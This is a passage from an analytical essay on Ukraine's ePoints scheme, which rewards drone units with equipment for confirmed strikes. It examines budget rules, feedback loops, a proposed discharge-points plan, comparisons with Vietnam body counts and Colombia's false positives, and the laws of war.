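and each point that another unit earns costs it about (B ÷ T) × s. The top unit has 11.1% of the points, so an extra point brings it about UAH 4,860 and a rival's point costs it about 600. For an average unit among 400, a rival's point costs less than UAH 14. A national budget share therefore gives most units little reason to hinder each other. If two units split a fund of their own and have equal scores, each loses as much from the other's point as it gains from one more of its own.

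Under either rule, a crew loses more than this by giving away a target. If it tells a neighbour about a tank instead of waiting for its own drone, it gives up 40 points, or about UAH 219,000 of equipment. Splitting the credit between the crew that finds a target and the crew that hits it would reduce that loss.

Under a threshold, units just below the required score have the most reason to keep trying. A unit with 1,950 points on the last day of the month will try to earn the missing 50, while a unit with 300 may give up and one that has reached the required 2,000 gains nothing by continuing. Units that have already qualified can pass targets to others without losing anything. Units can also trade credit dishonestly. Two units with 1,500 points each would both fall short, but one qualifies if the other lets it claim 500 of its points. The cost to the state depends on how many units qualify.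 If 250 did, they would use up the UAH 5 billion, and all 400 would need 8 billion.

Officials know exactly what a tournament will cost because they set the number and size of the prizes in advance. But a small difference in score can be worth a lot of money. A unit in eleventh place, 100 points behind the tenth, could gain UAH 500 million by destroying three more tanks, or by persuading an analyst to credit it with three that its rival destroyed. A unit in two-hundredth place would gain almost nothing by doing either. Of the four rules, this one gives close rivals the strongest reason not to help each other.

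Ukrainian university admissions combine a minimum score with a competition for places, as RBC-Ukraine's *Тестовий, рейтинговий і прохідний бал* explains. In 2026 an applicant had to answer at least 15% of the questions correctly in each subject, and slightly more in Ukrainian and history. State-funded places then went to the highest scorers. If 1,000 people compete for 560 places, the 560th-highest score becomes the cut-off. Applicants know the minimum in advance but learn the cut-off only after the places are filled.

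Tournaments can also reward advantages unrelated to the quality of the equipment. The Pentagon is choosing drone suppliers through a series of contests, described in Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow*. In June 2026 the Ukrainian company Stellarion faced 48 invited competitors in Michigan. Many were American companies that had had weeks to prepare, but export controls and slow shipping delayed the arrival of Stellarion's drones until that morning. Stellarion still advanced, but if it had performed slightly worse, a good drone might have been eliminated because of these delays. The Pentagon later postponed the next phase, partly to give Ukrainian companies more time.

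### What an ePoint is worth

The unit rankings are further evidence that Petrov's May figures date from 2026. The top scorer in those figures was Alpha, the special operations centre of Ukraine's security service. 24 Kanal's *"Альфа" СБУ уже 8 месяцев подряд возглавляет рейтинг эффективности подразделений Сил обороны* (2026) reports that Alpha led the ranking in October 2026 for the eighth month in a row, so its run began in March and included May.

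Brave1's director, Andriy Hrytseniuk, said in RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* (2026) that monthly ePoints orders had stayed at about UAH 5 billion since the spring. Dividing that by May's 914,101 points gives about UAH 5,470 per point, or $122 at the June 2026 exchange rate.

The National Guard's commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, wrote in November 2026 that its units had accumulated more than 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million. That is about $115 per point. According to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), the units earned the points for reconnaissance, robot deliveries and evacuations as well as strikes.

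The two estimates use different data but differ by only 6%. Neither is exact, because May's orders were partly made with points saved earlier and Pivnenko rounded his total. At $115 a point, the 12 points for a casualty are worth about $1,400 and the 40 for a destroyed tank about $4,600. These values are slightly higher than the estimates based on the ministry's order totals from March to June.

It is harder to tell which allocation rule produces this value. ArmyInform's *Troops Have Ordered 240,000 Drones Using Combat Points Through Brave1 Market* (2026) gives the defence minister's "formula", in which troops destroy the enemy and "the state pays", which sounds like a fixed price per point. Under that rule, monthly orders should rise when units earn more points, and confirmed hits almost doubled between January and June 2026. Orders that hold at UAH 5 billion would fit a fixed monthly budget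 better. Point totals for several consecutive months would help settle the question, because under a fixed budget a point would lose value whenever the total rose.

### When points grow faster than the budget

The money for ePoints comes from the defence ministry's 60% share of the income tax on military pay. Tax revenue rises when the state employs more soldiers or pays them more, while points rise when units hit more targets or officials raise the point values in the table, so the two can grow at different rates.

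In a month of heavy fighting, every unit uses more drones and earns more points. If each point has a fixed price, the ministry must then find more money, delay payment or lower the price. If units instead receive shares of a fixed budget based on their points, the value of each point falls automatically. This protects the budget but can hurt units when they most need equipment.

Saved points add to the risk because they are a claim on future budgets. The National Guard's 1.7 million points are nearly twice what all units earned in May, though it may have spent some of them already. If many units saved points for an offensive and spent them in the same week, the ministry might be unable to pay, even if the programme had balanced its books every month until then.

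A ministry can limit the risk by announcing a price for one quarter at a time and keeping a reserve. If it has UAH 5 billion a month and expects units to earn a million points a month, a price of UAH 4,500 per point instead of 5,000 leaves UAH 500 million in reserve, and the full budget covers up to 1.11 million points. If units earn more than that, the ministry can lower the price for the next quarter's points without devaluing those already earned.

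In September 2026 the ministry confirmed that it was paying ePoints manufacturers late. Ihor Fedirko, executive director of the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, said in Censor.net's *State owes manufacturers hundreds of millions of hryvnias for "E-points"* that the ministry owed individual companies between UAH 24 million (about $530,000) and hundreds of millions. Most of them were smaller manufacturers, and some already had trouble paying wages.

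Fedirko blamed the payment delays on a budget law that took effect on 24 June. The law requires parliament's defence committee to approve the general purposes for which the ministry uses its share of the tax, but sets the committee no deadline. According to Delo.ua's *Міноборони підтвердило затримки виплат за "єБали"* (2026), the ministry instead cited a plan to refinance the programme with European Union loans, which required extra procedures, and planned changes to the points system. It promised to pay for everything companies had delivered and said the programme had money until the end of the year.

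Units' points kept their value during the delays, while small drone makers had to wait for their money, which suggests that these manufacturers may carry the risk when payments are late. The state had tried to ease that pressure in the spring by offering manufacturers advances of up to 70% of an order's value, Delo.ua also reported. Nobody in this dispute said that units had earned too many points, so the delays are not evidence that the points outgrew the budget.

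By then, units had ordered UAH 51.9 billion of equipment since the move to Brave1 Market and received almost 40 billion. This left the ministry committed to about 12 billion of equipment that had yet to arrive, or more than two months' orders. Drones also have to be paid for well before they are used, and President Zelensky said in UNN's *If the drone orders are not paid for in October–November* that those for January and February needed financing in the autumn. He was speaking of all drone purchases, but the same lead times limit how quickly units could receive equipment for a month's points, even with extra money.

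### How a small lead grows

A simple model shows how much the feedback loop can matter when an army allocates drones by points. Two units, one in the east and one in the west, start with 50 drones each. Every month a drone earns 1 point in the western unit and 1.1 in the eastern one, and the army then divides the next 100 drones in proportion to each unit's points.

After one month the eastern unit has 1.1 times as many drones as the western one. After two months it has 1.1 × 1.1 times as many, and after n months its share of the drones is

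1.1ⁿ ÷ (1.1ⁿ + 1).

The table compares this with a rule that splits half the drones equally and lets only the other half follow the points.

| Months | Eastern unit's share if all drones follow points | Eastern unit's share if half are split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 52.1% |
| 6 | 63.9% | 52.3% |
| 12 | 75.8% | 52.4% |
| 24 | 90.8% | 52.4% |

If all drones are allocated by points, a 10% advantage grows into a three-to-one lead within a year, and the lead keeps growing. Sharing half the drones equally prevents this by pulling the shares back towards 50% every month. The eastern unit's lead then stays about the same size as its advantage.

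Concentrating the drones gains little even if the eastern unit is better. With an equal split, the units earn 105 points a month. With the split reached after twelve months, they earn 107.6, about 2.5% more, but the western unit has lost half its drones. If the eastern unit's advantage disappears, so does the gain, and the western unit still has too few drones to show how well it can perform.

The advantage may come entirely from where a unit is fighting. Suppose the crews are equally good but the Russians are attacking in the east, so a drone there finds 10% more targets. The eastern crews would earn the same points as if they were more skilled. Sending more drones east may still be sensible while the attacks last, but they should go to whichever unit holds that sector. If the eastern unit moves to a quiet area, it should not keep its large stock of drones merely because of its old scores.

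Comparing units that work in the same sector helps separate skill from opportunity. Swapping two units between sectors would help more, but an army can rarely do that just to improve its statistics.

The model probably exaggerates the growth, because it assumes that a unit's hundredth drone earns as many points as its first, whereas units run out of targets and trained pilots. If doubling a unit's drones raised its points by only about 41%, the same 10% advantage would make the eastern unit's share level off at about 55%. ePoints also supplies only some of the drones. If it supplied 20%, Shevko's figure for many units in 2025, and the army split the rest equally, the eastern unit's share would settle at 50.6%. That figure would be higher today if the programme's share of supply has grown.

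Compounding could explain Alpha's eight months in first place, but a large, skilled unit with a constant supply of targets could lead for just as long without it. The number of Russian soldiers Alpha claimed rose from more than 8,000 in May, according to Glavcom's *СБУ оприлюднила результати роботи найефективнішого підрозділу* (2026), to nearly 11,000 in October. To detect compounding, the ministry would need to compare each unit's share of the points with the number of drones it had at the start of the month.

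### Patrols and recorded crime

Police forces met the same problem when they began to send patrols where software predicted crime. The software learns partly from crimes that officers discover where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed mathematically how this can send police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate.

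They represent the software's record of crime as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has two districts, Riverside with red balls and Hillside with black ones. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Riverside's share of the balls is therefore its chance of receiving the next patrol.

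In an example with invented rates, a patrol discovers a crime on 55% of days in Riverside and 50% in Hillside. Dividing patrols in proportion to these rates would send 52.4% of them to Riverside, but in the urn model Riverside's share moves towards 100% over time. Its patrols discover crime slightly more often, so it gains balls slightly faster than its current share would justify, and nothing corrects the imbalance. The police eventually get almost no information about Hillside because they hardly go there.

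Chance can create the imbalance even when the districts are identical. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and both districts have a 50% discovery rate, Riverside's long-run share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. A few lucky discoveries in the first week can influence patrols for years. Similarly, a drone unit that happens to start well could stay ahead of an equally good one.

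Ensign and colleagues' correction gives less weight to discoveries in places that police visit often. With two districts, the police keep a discovery only with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols. Suppose Riverside receives 80% of them. The expected number of new balls per day is then:

- Riverside: 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.088
- Hillside: 0.2 × 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.080

The ratio is 1.1, the same as the ratio of the discovery rates, however the patrols are divided. The urn therefore settles at 52.4% for Riverside. The correction only changes the data that enter the software, so a police force can use it without knowing how the software works.

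Reports from residents also help, since people can call the police from a district without patrols. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the runaway effect but don't remove it unless the correction is also applied.

The equivalent for a drone programme is to compare points per drone instead of total points. In the model of the two units, this would give the eastern unit 52.4% of the drones every month. It would need an honest count of the drones each unit has flown, but it would also give units a reason to hide drones or avoid difficult missions. It still wouldn't show which unit is more skilled, because a sector full of targets raises points per drone too. Similarly, the police correction recovers the rate at which patrols discover crime, but that rate will still be misleading if officers search people more readily in Riverside.

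### Predictions that change their own data

Computer scientists study these loops under the name performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the term for predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. For example, a forecast of crime changes where officers look for it.

When people act on a model's predictions, they can affect the data the model is later trained on. A model is performatively stable if its settings give the lowest average error on the data that result from its own use. Retraining it on those data changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining reaches a stable point with nearly the lowest possible error. Roughly, small changes in the predictions must not change the data too much.

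Stable results can be a poor sign of quality. Suppose that, in the model where all drones are allocated by points, the army predicts that the eastern unit will earn all of next month's points and gives it every drone. The western unit then has no drones and earns nothing, so the prediction comes true. The same will happen every month, even if the western crews have since become better. An auditor who only compared predictions with results would find no errors.

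*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) studies the gap between a stable model and the best one, which has the lowest average error on the data that results from its own use. In one mathematical example, methods that search for a stable model arrive at the worst possible one. The paper calls stability "a vacuous guarantee of performance" in some cases where predictions are self-fulfilling.

*Performative Prediction*, a review of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), distinguishes between accuracy a model gains by learning how people behave and accuracy it gains by steering them towards what it predicted. It also discusses "performative power", a measure of how far a platform can steer its participants through predictions. In a points system, that power depends on how much of a unit's equipment is allocated by score, so a guaranteed minimum supply reduces it.

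This overlaps with Goodhart's law, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns against equating the two. A self-fulfilling prediction can appear increasingly reliable while the allocation gets worse, even if nobody games the metric.

### Points for discharge

Points can also reward individuals. In November 2026 Ukraine's military ombudsman, Olha Reshetylova, proposed that mobilised soldiers could leave the army after collecting 12 points and be exempt from another call-up for a year. Unlike ePoints, this scheme would reward service rather than results, and it is still only a proposal. The monthly values below come from Glavred's *Звільнення з армії за 12 балів*.

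| Type of service | Points per month | Months to reach 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out combat orders in the combat zone | 1 | 12 |
| In the combat zone without combat orders | 0.4 | 30 |
| Specified special tasks outside the combat zone | 0.33 | About 36 |
| Other service outside the combat zone | 0.2 | 60 |

Treatment and rehabilitation after a wound would earn extra points. Soldiers who reached 12 points and chose to stay would receive an additional UAH 50,000 (about $1,100) a month. The ombudsman's office also proposed a simpler alternative in which each month in the combat zone would count as three. After 18 months there, a soldier would be credited with four and a half years and could apply for discharge.

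The main argument for the scheme is predictability. Mobilised soldiers currently serve without a fixed end date, and Reshetylova says that not knowing when they can go home demoralises them. With a points total, each soldier could see how much service remained, and the army could plan replacements. The points would also reflect that a month of combat is harder on a person than a month at a depot.

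This rule sets a threshold, so one soldier's points do not reduce another's, and no one earns more by exaggerating a strike. The temptation is instead to misclassify months, because a month with combat orders counts for two and a half times as much as one without them in the same zone. A commander who writes the orders could speed up a friend's discharge by recording more combat months, or keep a valuable soldier by recording fewer. The army would need to check service records as carefully as ePoints analysts check videos.

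Viktor Taran, an army officer and commentator, likes the idea but objects to how few points soldiers would earn for service in the rear. At 0.2 points a month, a mechanic or instructor would serve for five years, on basic pay of about UAH 20,000 a month. Taran calls this serfdom with a points system. He argues that the army assigns soldiers to these jobs and that the front would not last a week without them. He proposes at least 0.5 points a month, which would reduce the five years to two.

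His point about assignment matters because the five-to-one ratio could serve either as an incentive to volunteer for combat or as compensation for danger and exhaustion. The incentive has no effect on soldiers who cannot change their posting. The ratio is easier to defend as compensation, but officials still have to explain why a month of combat should count as much as five months in the rear, rather than two or three.

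Taran also wants points to count from the first day of service, so that people who volunteered in 2022 do not start again from zero. That seems fair, but it would greatly increase the number who qualify at once. A soldier mobilised at the start of March 2022 had served 57 months by the end of November 2026. Even if they had spent all that time in the rear, they would have 11.4 points and need only three more months. Almost anyone who had served that long, including a month under combat orders, would already qualify.

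Reshetylova has ruled out releasing everyone at once, because losing the most experienced fighters together would badly weaken the defence. If more soldiers qualified than the army could replace, it would have to put them in a queue, and a soldier who reached 12 points would not know when he could go home. Her office therefore wants an audit of the army's staffing before any scheme begins. The General Staff, the defence ministry and parliament would make the decision.

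## When the reward is for killing

Ukraine's proposed discharge points would reward soldiers for time served, but ePoints mostly rewards strikes, many of which kill people. A badly designed rule could therefore get people killed as well as waste money. Earlier, the American army in Vietnam and the Colombian army in its war with left-wing guerrillas judged their officers partly by how many of the enemy they killed. Both armies killed thousands of civilians and reported many of them as enemy dead.

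### Body counts in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam could not easily measure progress by territory, because there was no front line and guerrillas returned to villages once American troops had left. General William Westmoreland planned instead to reach a "crossover point", at which his forces would kill enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced. Headquarters had every unit report how many bodies it counted to track how close that point was. President Zelensky's target of 50,000 Russian losses a month is based on the same idea, although his figure includes the seriously wounded.

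The body count mattered to officers because many commanded a battalion for only about six months. A superior's written evaluation of those months could make or end a career, and enemy dead were one of the few results an officer could show in so short a time. In 1970 the US Army War College surveyed officers for its *Study on Military Professionalism*, which Westmoreland had ordered after the My Lai massacre. Many complained of superiors who put their own careers first, and of pressure to report flattering or false statistics. Nick Turse's *Kill Anything That Moves* (2013) also describes units that rewarded ordinary soldiers for kills with extra leave or beer.

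The counting rules made this worse because units could count dead men of fighting age as enemy soldiers, as well as people known to have carried arms. A farmer shot while running from a helicopter could therefore be reported as an enemy soldier. The error was in how the dead were classified, so counting the bodies more carefully would not have corrected it.

From December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a densely populated farming region. Its commander for most of that time, Major General Julian Ewell, pressed his officers hard for higher body counts. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The Army said that weapons were hard to collect because many of the kills were made from helicopters or at night, and that many guerrillas carried none. *Pacification's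 Deadly Price* (1972), a Newsweek investigation by Kevin Buckley and Alexander Shimkin, cited one official's estimate that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians.

The Army's inspector general privately reached a similar view that year. His office wrote that civilian casualties may have numbered between 5,000 and 7,000, but few people knew of this until Turse published it in 2008. Most writers read the figure as deaths, although "casualties" can include the wounded. If all of these people died and the division counted every one as an enemy, civilians made up between 46% and 64% of its body count, but the inspector general did not establish either condition. Ewell had moved up to a larger command before the operation ended.

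Many senior officers said afterwards that they had not believed in the measure. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and about two thirds replied. He reported in *The War Managers* (1977) that only 2% of respondents thought the body count a valid way to measure progress, while 61% said that units often inflated it. The count was easy to condemn by the time he asked them, but they had run the system and had little reason to make it look worse than it was.

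### Colombia's false positives

Colombia's army put more weight on combat kills after Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002 and promised to defeat the guerrillas. Commanders compared brigades by the number of enemy dead they reported. Soldiers in units with high numbers could expect medals, leave or places on courses, and officers were more likely to be promoted. In November 2005 a secret defence ministry directive also set payments for information that led to a guerrilla's capture or death, from about 3.8 million pesos (some $1,700) for an ordinary fighter up to 5 billion for a top leader. The ministry meant this money for informants, but some soldiers and their accomplices got a share of it.

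Some soldiers murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. In the best-known cases, in 2008, recruiters offered work to poor young men from Soacha, a town beside Bogotá, and delivered them to soldiers hundreds of kilometres away. The soldiers shot them and placed weapons beside the bodies. Colombians call such deaths "false positives" because the army called a successful result a "positive".

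The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal set up under the 2016 peace agreement, announced in February 2021 that at least 6,402 people had died in this way between 2002 and 2008. Ordinary prosecutors had previously counted 2,248 between 1988 and 2014. Comparing the number of bodies with the number of weapons, which raised suspicion about Speedy Express, would have been useless in Colombia because the killers planted weapons with the bodies.

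In *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Leopoldo Fergusson and colleagues examined where false positives rose most after the army's rewards became stronger. They combined reports of these killings, collected by a Colombian human rights organisation, with data on municipalities, their courts and the brigades responsible for each municipality.

Part of their comparison relied on rank. Both colonels and generals commanded Colombian brigades, and colonels had more to gain from a good record because they could still be promoted to general. In an invented example, false positives rise from 2 a year to 4 in a group of municipalities under generals, and from 2 to 7 in a similar group under colonels. A more intense war everywhere could explain the increase of 2 that both groups share. The colonels' stronger wish for promotion may explain the additional 3 in the second group.

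Acemoglu and colleagues found a larger increase where colonels commanded more of the brigades and where local courts were weaker, which they judged from complaints against judicial officials. Where colonels commanded more of the brigades, security did not noticeably improve during the period of strong incentives, and the courts got worse, so the rewards may have damaged one of the few checks on them.

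The study's data contain only the killings that somebody outside the army noticed and reported, and reporting may have been better in some places than in others. The army didn't assign colonels at random, so the areas they commanded in may have differed in other ways. A comparison between municipalities also can't show how many of the 6,402 people would have lived without the rewards, or separate the effect of promotion from that of money and leave.

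In November 2007 the Colombian high command told units to value demobilised guerrillas above captured ones, and captured ones above dead ones. Soldiers still murdered the young men from Soacha the next year. Such murders declined sharply after the scandal became public that autumn and the government dismissed 27 officers and soldiers. The new ranking may have saved some lives, but it did not stop the murders while soldiers expected to go unpunished.

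### How far ePoints resembles them

All three armies used enemy deaths to measure a unit's performance. They differed in who gained from the count and how it was checked.

| | Vietnam | Colombia | ePoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains, and what | Officers, through evaluations; some soldiers, through leave | Officers and soldiers, through promotion, medals and leave; informants, through cash | Units, through equipment |
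| Usual evidence | The unit's own count | A body, often with a planted weapon | Video from two drones |
| Who checks it | Mostly the officers' own superiors | Mostly the officers' own superiors, and sometimes local courts | Analysts in Kyiv |
| What the evidence can miss | Whether the dead were fighters | Whether the dead were fighters, or died in combat at all | Attacks that units do not submit, and sometimes who the target was |

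The largest difference is that a Ukrainian unit must supply video to earn points, whereas a battalion in the Mekong Delta could earn credit for a number in a report. When the founder of one drone unit showed Shuster the scheme's first ranking, he called the scheme an "antidote" to false reporting (*How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare*, 2025). A murder like those in Colombia would also be hard to pass off as a drone strike, because two cameras film the attack and neighbouring units know the ground.

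Video is weaker evidence of who died. Shuster watched a night-camera clip of an explosive landing on a Russian soldier who appeared as little more than a white blob. "That's six points," Fedorov told him. The crew may have identified the soldier from other drones or from his location, and nothing in the account suggests a mistake. But an analyst with only that clip could confirm the explosion more easily than the man's identity. Fewer civilians live near the front in Ukraine than lived in the Mekong Delta, which lowers the risk of mistaking civilians for soldiers, but some have stayed in towns under attack.

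Rewarding units with equipment also weakens any one soldier's motive to cheat. The 12 points for killing a Russian soldier bring a unit about $1,400 of equipment. Split among 500 people, that is less than $3 each, and nobody can take the equipment home. Russia, by contrast, pays its soldiers in cash, and Shuster reports that they can earn thousands of dollars for destroying a tank or capturing a village.

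This protection is weaker for commanders. In Vietnam and Colombia, career rewards mattered most to commanders, and Ukrainian commanders can also gain in reputation. Some have appeared on talk shows and printed their unit's logo on T-shirts, helped by the publicity that a high ranking brings. The government has not announced any rule that links promotion to points. If it introduced one, or if superiors began informally using the ranking to decide promotions, ePoints would be much more like the systems that failed.

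### The rules that apply

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds both sides in a war whoever started it. Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which contains the rules that matter most for a points table:

- Distinction: forces may attack combatants and military objects, but never civilians or civilian objects.
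- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians.
- Proportionality: forces may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Protection of people hors de combat: nobody may attack a person who has clearly surrendered, is in the enemy's power or is too badly wounded or sick to defend himself, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

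None of these rules forbids a state from rewarding lawful attacks. Russian soldiers who have not surrendered or become helpless are lawful targets even while resting or retreating, so a table that assigns a value to hitting them is not unlawful for that reason alone. But it could give crews a reason to break the rules or follow them less carefully.

A single national points value for each type of target is a poor guide to proportionality. Destroying a rocket launcher earns up to 50 points whether it is about to fire on a city or has broken down beside an inhabited house. Proportionality depends on what the particular attack would achieve, which could justify some risk to civilians in the first case and almost none in the second. The drones a unit hopes to buy with its points would benefit the unit, but they should not be weighed against that risk because they are not part of the concrete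 and direct advantage of destroying the launcher.

The rule on precautions also covers the choice between targets. If two attacks would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that seems likely to endanger civilians less. Suppose a crew could hit a tank in a village for 40 points or an ammunition truck in an open field for 20, and either would stop the same assault. Under the rule, the crew should attack the truck. But the values that officials have described include no deduction for harm to civilians, so the crew would earn 20 fewer points for doing so.

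Software can make it less clear who has taken these precautions. Some units have begun to experiment with drones whose software can decide when to fire, and Fedorov told Shuster that their strikes count towards the bonus like any others: "A kill is a kill." The developer of the Vampire, a heavy Ukrainian bomber drone, said his company had the technology for fully autonomous targeting but would not give it to units until it could reliably prevent errors. A points table that rewards both kinds of strike equally gives units no reason to be as cautious as he is.

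### A soldier captured, wounded or dead

The table supports the law most clearly in its reward for prisoners. Mills's *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine* still reported the tenfold multiplier for captures in August 2026.

A capture earns 120 points and a kill earns 12, so even a small chance of a capture can be worth taking. Suppose a drone crew finds a Russian soldier in a dugout and a strike would have a 60% chance of killing him. The strike is worth 7.2 points on average. Trying to persuade him to surrender is worth the same if it works 6% of the time, leaving aside the drone's battery and the danger to whoever collects him. Robots can reduce that danger. Zelensky said in spring 2026 that Ukrainian drones and ground robots had taken a position without infantry after its defenders surrendered, although The Washington Post could not verify this.

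The multiplier helps only soldiers whom Ukrainian forces can bring in. A soldier who surrenders to a drone 15 kilometres behind the Russian line has the same legal protection once his intention is clear, but the crew cannot collect him and earns nothing for leaving him alone. A strike on him would be unlawful and should also earn nothing. To withhold the points, the analysts would need to see the moments before the attack, because footage that began after he had raised and lowered his hands would look like an ordinary strike. Neither the BBC nor The Washington Post reports that any crew has killed a surrendering soldier for points, but the problem lies in the scheme's design and would exist even if no crew had done so.

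It is less clear whether wounding a soldier earns as much as killing one. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* reports that wounding a soldier earns 8 points and killing one earns 12, citing The Times of London for both figures. These figures are consistent with a Washington Post report that officials doubled the points for "gravely wounding or killing a soldier", if wounding previously earned 4 points and killing 6.

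The best evidence that killing and wounding have a single value is that Brave1's director said a "casualty" was worth 12 points, but he may have been giving the figure for a death as shorthand. Separate values therefore seem more likely. That conclusion could easily be wrong, because the points table is classified and the only precise figure for wounding is second-hand.

If the figures of 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing one are right, a unit that has wounded a soldier could gain by striking him again. If the analysts award only the difference, the second strike earns 4 points, or about $460, which is roughly the price of a simple FPV drone, so the unit would gain little. If they treat the second strike as a new claim, it earns 12 points, and the incentive is much stronger. Officials have not explained which method they use.

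A second strike on a wounded man can be lawful, for example if he keeps firing or is crawling back to his unit with his rifle. But he is no longer a lawful target once he is unconscious or unable to defend himself, however many points his death would earn. Crews have to judge the difference in seconds from a small picture, and rewarding deaths risks biasing them towards striking again.

Giving both results 12 points would reduce the problem but not remove it. The Post's wording suggests that only a grave wound counts, and an analyst can recognise a motionless body more easily than a grave wound, so a crew might strike again to make sure it has proof. A better rule would award the full value to the first strike that puts a soldier out of the fight and nothing for any later strike on the same person, unless the video shows that he was still fighting. The ministry could also publish this rule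 without revealing the rest of the table.

Ukrainian units also earn points for saving their own soldiers, and Al-Majdalani (2026) writes in *Gamified War in Ukraine* that evacuating a wounded comrade with a ground robot now earns more than hitting an infantry position. He argues that in such systems the law comes to look less like an outside limit and more like a set of design choices. On that view, military lawyers should help decide how many points a prisoner is worth and how to treat a second strike, because these are legal decisions as well as military ones.

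### Recorded evidence and lawful conduct

Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, two US Army lawyers, argue in an article for the Lieber Institute that the scheme can encourage lawful conduct. In their view, a soldier who must film an attack to be paid for it has to show that the target was military. Investigators can later use the recording to examine a suspected war crime, and a soldier who knows this has a reason to obey the law. The Geneva Conventions require states to punish grave breaches. Bird and Lukomski infer from this a duty to preserve the evidence an investigation would need, although the Conventions do not expressly impose one.

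A recording can also protect soldiers who acted lawfully. It shows roughly what the crew could see when it decided to attack and any precautions it took, so it can help disprove a false accusation. Bird and Lukomski add that buying drones through the state marketplace is legally safer than buying them privately, because governments have to review new weapons for legality and unvetted drones may leak data.

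They concede that, besides the risk of units withholding footage of questionable attacks, the promise of points may encourage more strikes overall, including hasty ones based on incomplete intelligence. But they argue that Ukraine is so short of munitions that crews have good reason not to waste them.

That reply only partly works, because units can use points to replace the munitions they fire. If a drone costs $500 and a confirmed hit on a soldier brings $1,400 of equipment, a strike pays for itself on average when its chance of success is above about 36%. Scarcity therefore discourages attacks that will probably miss, but it does much less to discourage an attack that will probably hit someone the crew has not properly identified, unless the analysts are likely to notice and refuse the points.

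The argument depends on someone reviewing the footage for lawfulness. Bird and Lukomski assume that the scheme rewards only lawful attacks, but they also observe that it does not seem designed to give leaders a mandate to question operational decisions. The analysts in Kyiv confirm claims, but deciding whether a wounded man was still fighting is a different job and needs different training.

In July 2007 an American helicopter crew in Baghdad killed a group of men that included two employees of the Reuters news agency, and the helicopter's camera recorded the attack. The Army investigated and cleared the crew. Reuters asked for the video but did not get it, and the public saw it only when WikiLeaks published it in 2010. Bird and Lukomski cite the footage for both its value as evidence and its ethical ambiguity. The recording eventually made it possible to argue about the attack, but for nearly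 three years outsiders could not use it to judge what had happened.

ePoints still leaves better evidence than Vietnam's body counts did, and Bird and Lukomski are right that this is valuable. The deterrent would be much stronger if lawyers from outside the units took part in random checks of footage that nobody had submitted for points. Colombia's experience suggests that those lawyers would also need protection from commanders who depend on the scores.

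### Killing as a game

Many people object to the scheme even if it breaks no law. In August 2026 Sir Rich Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, published an essay in the Heywood Quarterly about a visit to the front near Pokrovsk. Parker (2026) recounts in *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine ‘kill zone’* that Knighton watched a drone unit in a secret headquarters with a wall of large screens. An independent assessor reviewed each attack, and every confirmed kill was added to the totals for the day, week and month. The total rose by eight in the two hours he was there. He was then shown the website where the points buy new drones, which looked like any other online shop.

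Knighton admired the Ukrainians' resolve but was uncomfortable with what he called the gamification of killing. The word appears once in Parker's article as "glamorification", but the article's introduction uses "gamification", and so does Glavcom, which also drew on the essay itself. Knighton objected to the resemblance to a game and did not accuse the unit of anything unlawful.

Ukrainian soldiers disagree about rewarding kills. Dymytro, who complained to the BBC about disputed hits, also thought the idea was morally wrong and came from the habit of turning everything into profit, "even our own damned death". A soldier with the call sign Jack, from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade, said his comrades were worn out and hardly anything besides the rewards still motivated them. Oleksandr, of the 59th Brigade, was enthusiastic. "We are waging a cyberpunk war," he told The Telegraph, as quoted in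 The Lowdown Blog's *Ukraine's 'Army of Drones' Bonus Drives 31% Monthly Increase In Kills* (2026).

Dymytro objects to the exchange rate that a points table creates between lives and goods. In 2025 a unit needed 43 points to get a Vampire drone, according to Shuster, which at 6 points each was about seven dead soldiers. Someone who finds it degrading to put a death and a drone on the same scale will still object even if the table shortens the war. Armies have long counted kills and honoured the soldiers with the most, as air forces did with fighter aces, but those honours did not set an exchange rate between deaths and equipment.

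Others worry about what the scheme does to the people who use it. Gyunduz Mamedov, a former Ukrainian prosecutor who advises the armed forces on the ethics of drone warfare, told Shuster that he wants soldiers to come home "as human beings, not as killing machines". He fears that some of the new systems make war feel less real. The psychologist of a leading drone unit said that its pilots seldom showed signs of psychological harm, because the violence was more abstract to them. This could mean that distance protects them, or it could be the effect Mamedov fears, and one psychologist's impression in the scheme's second month isn't enough to tell which.

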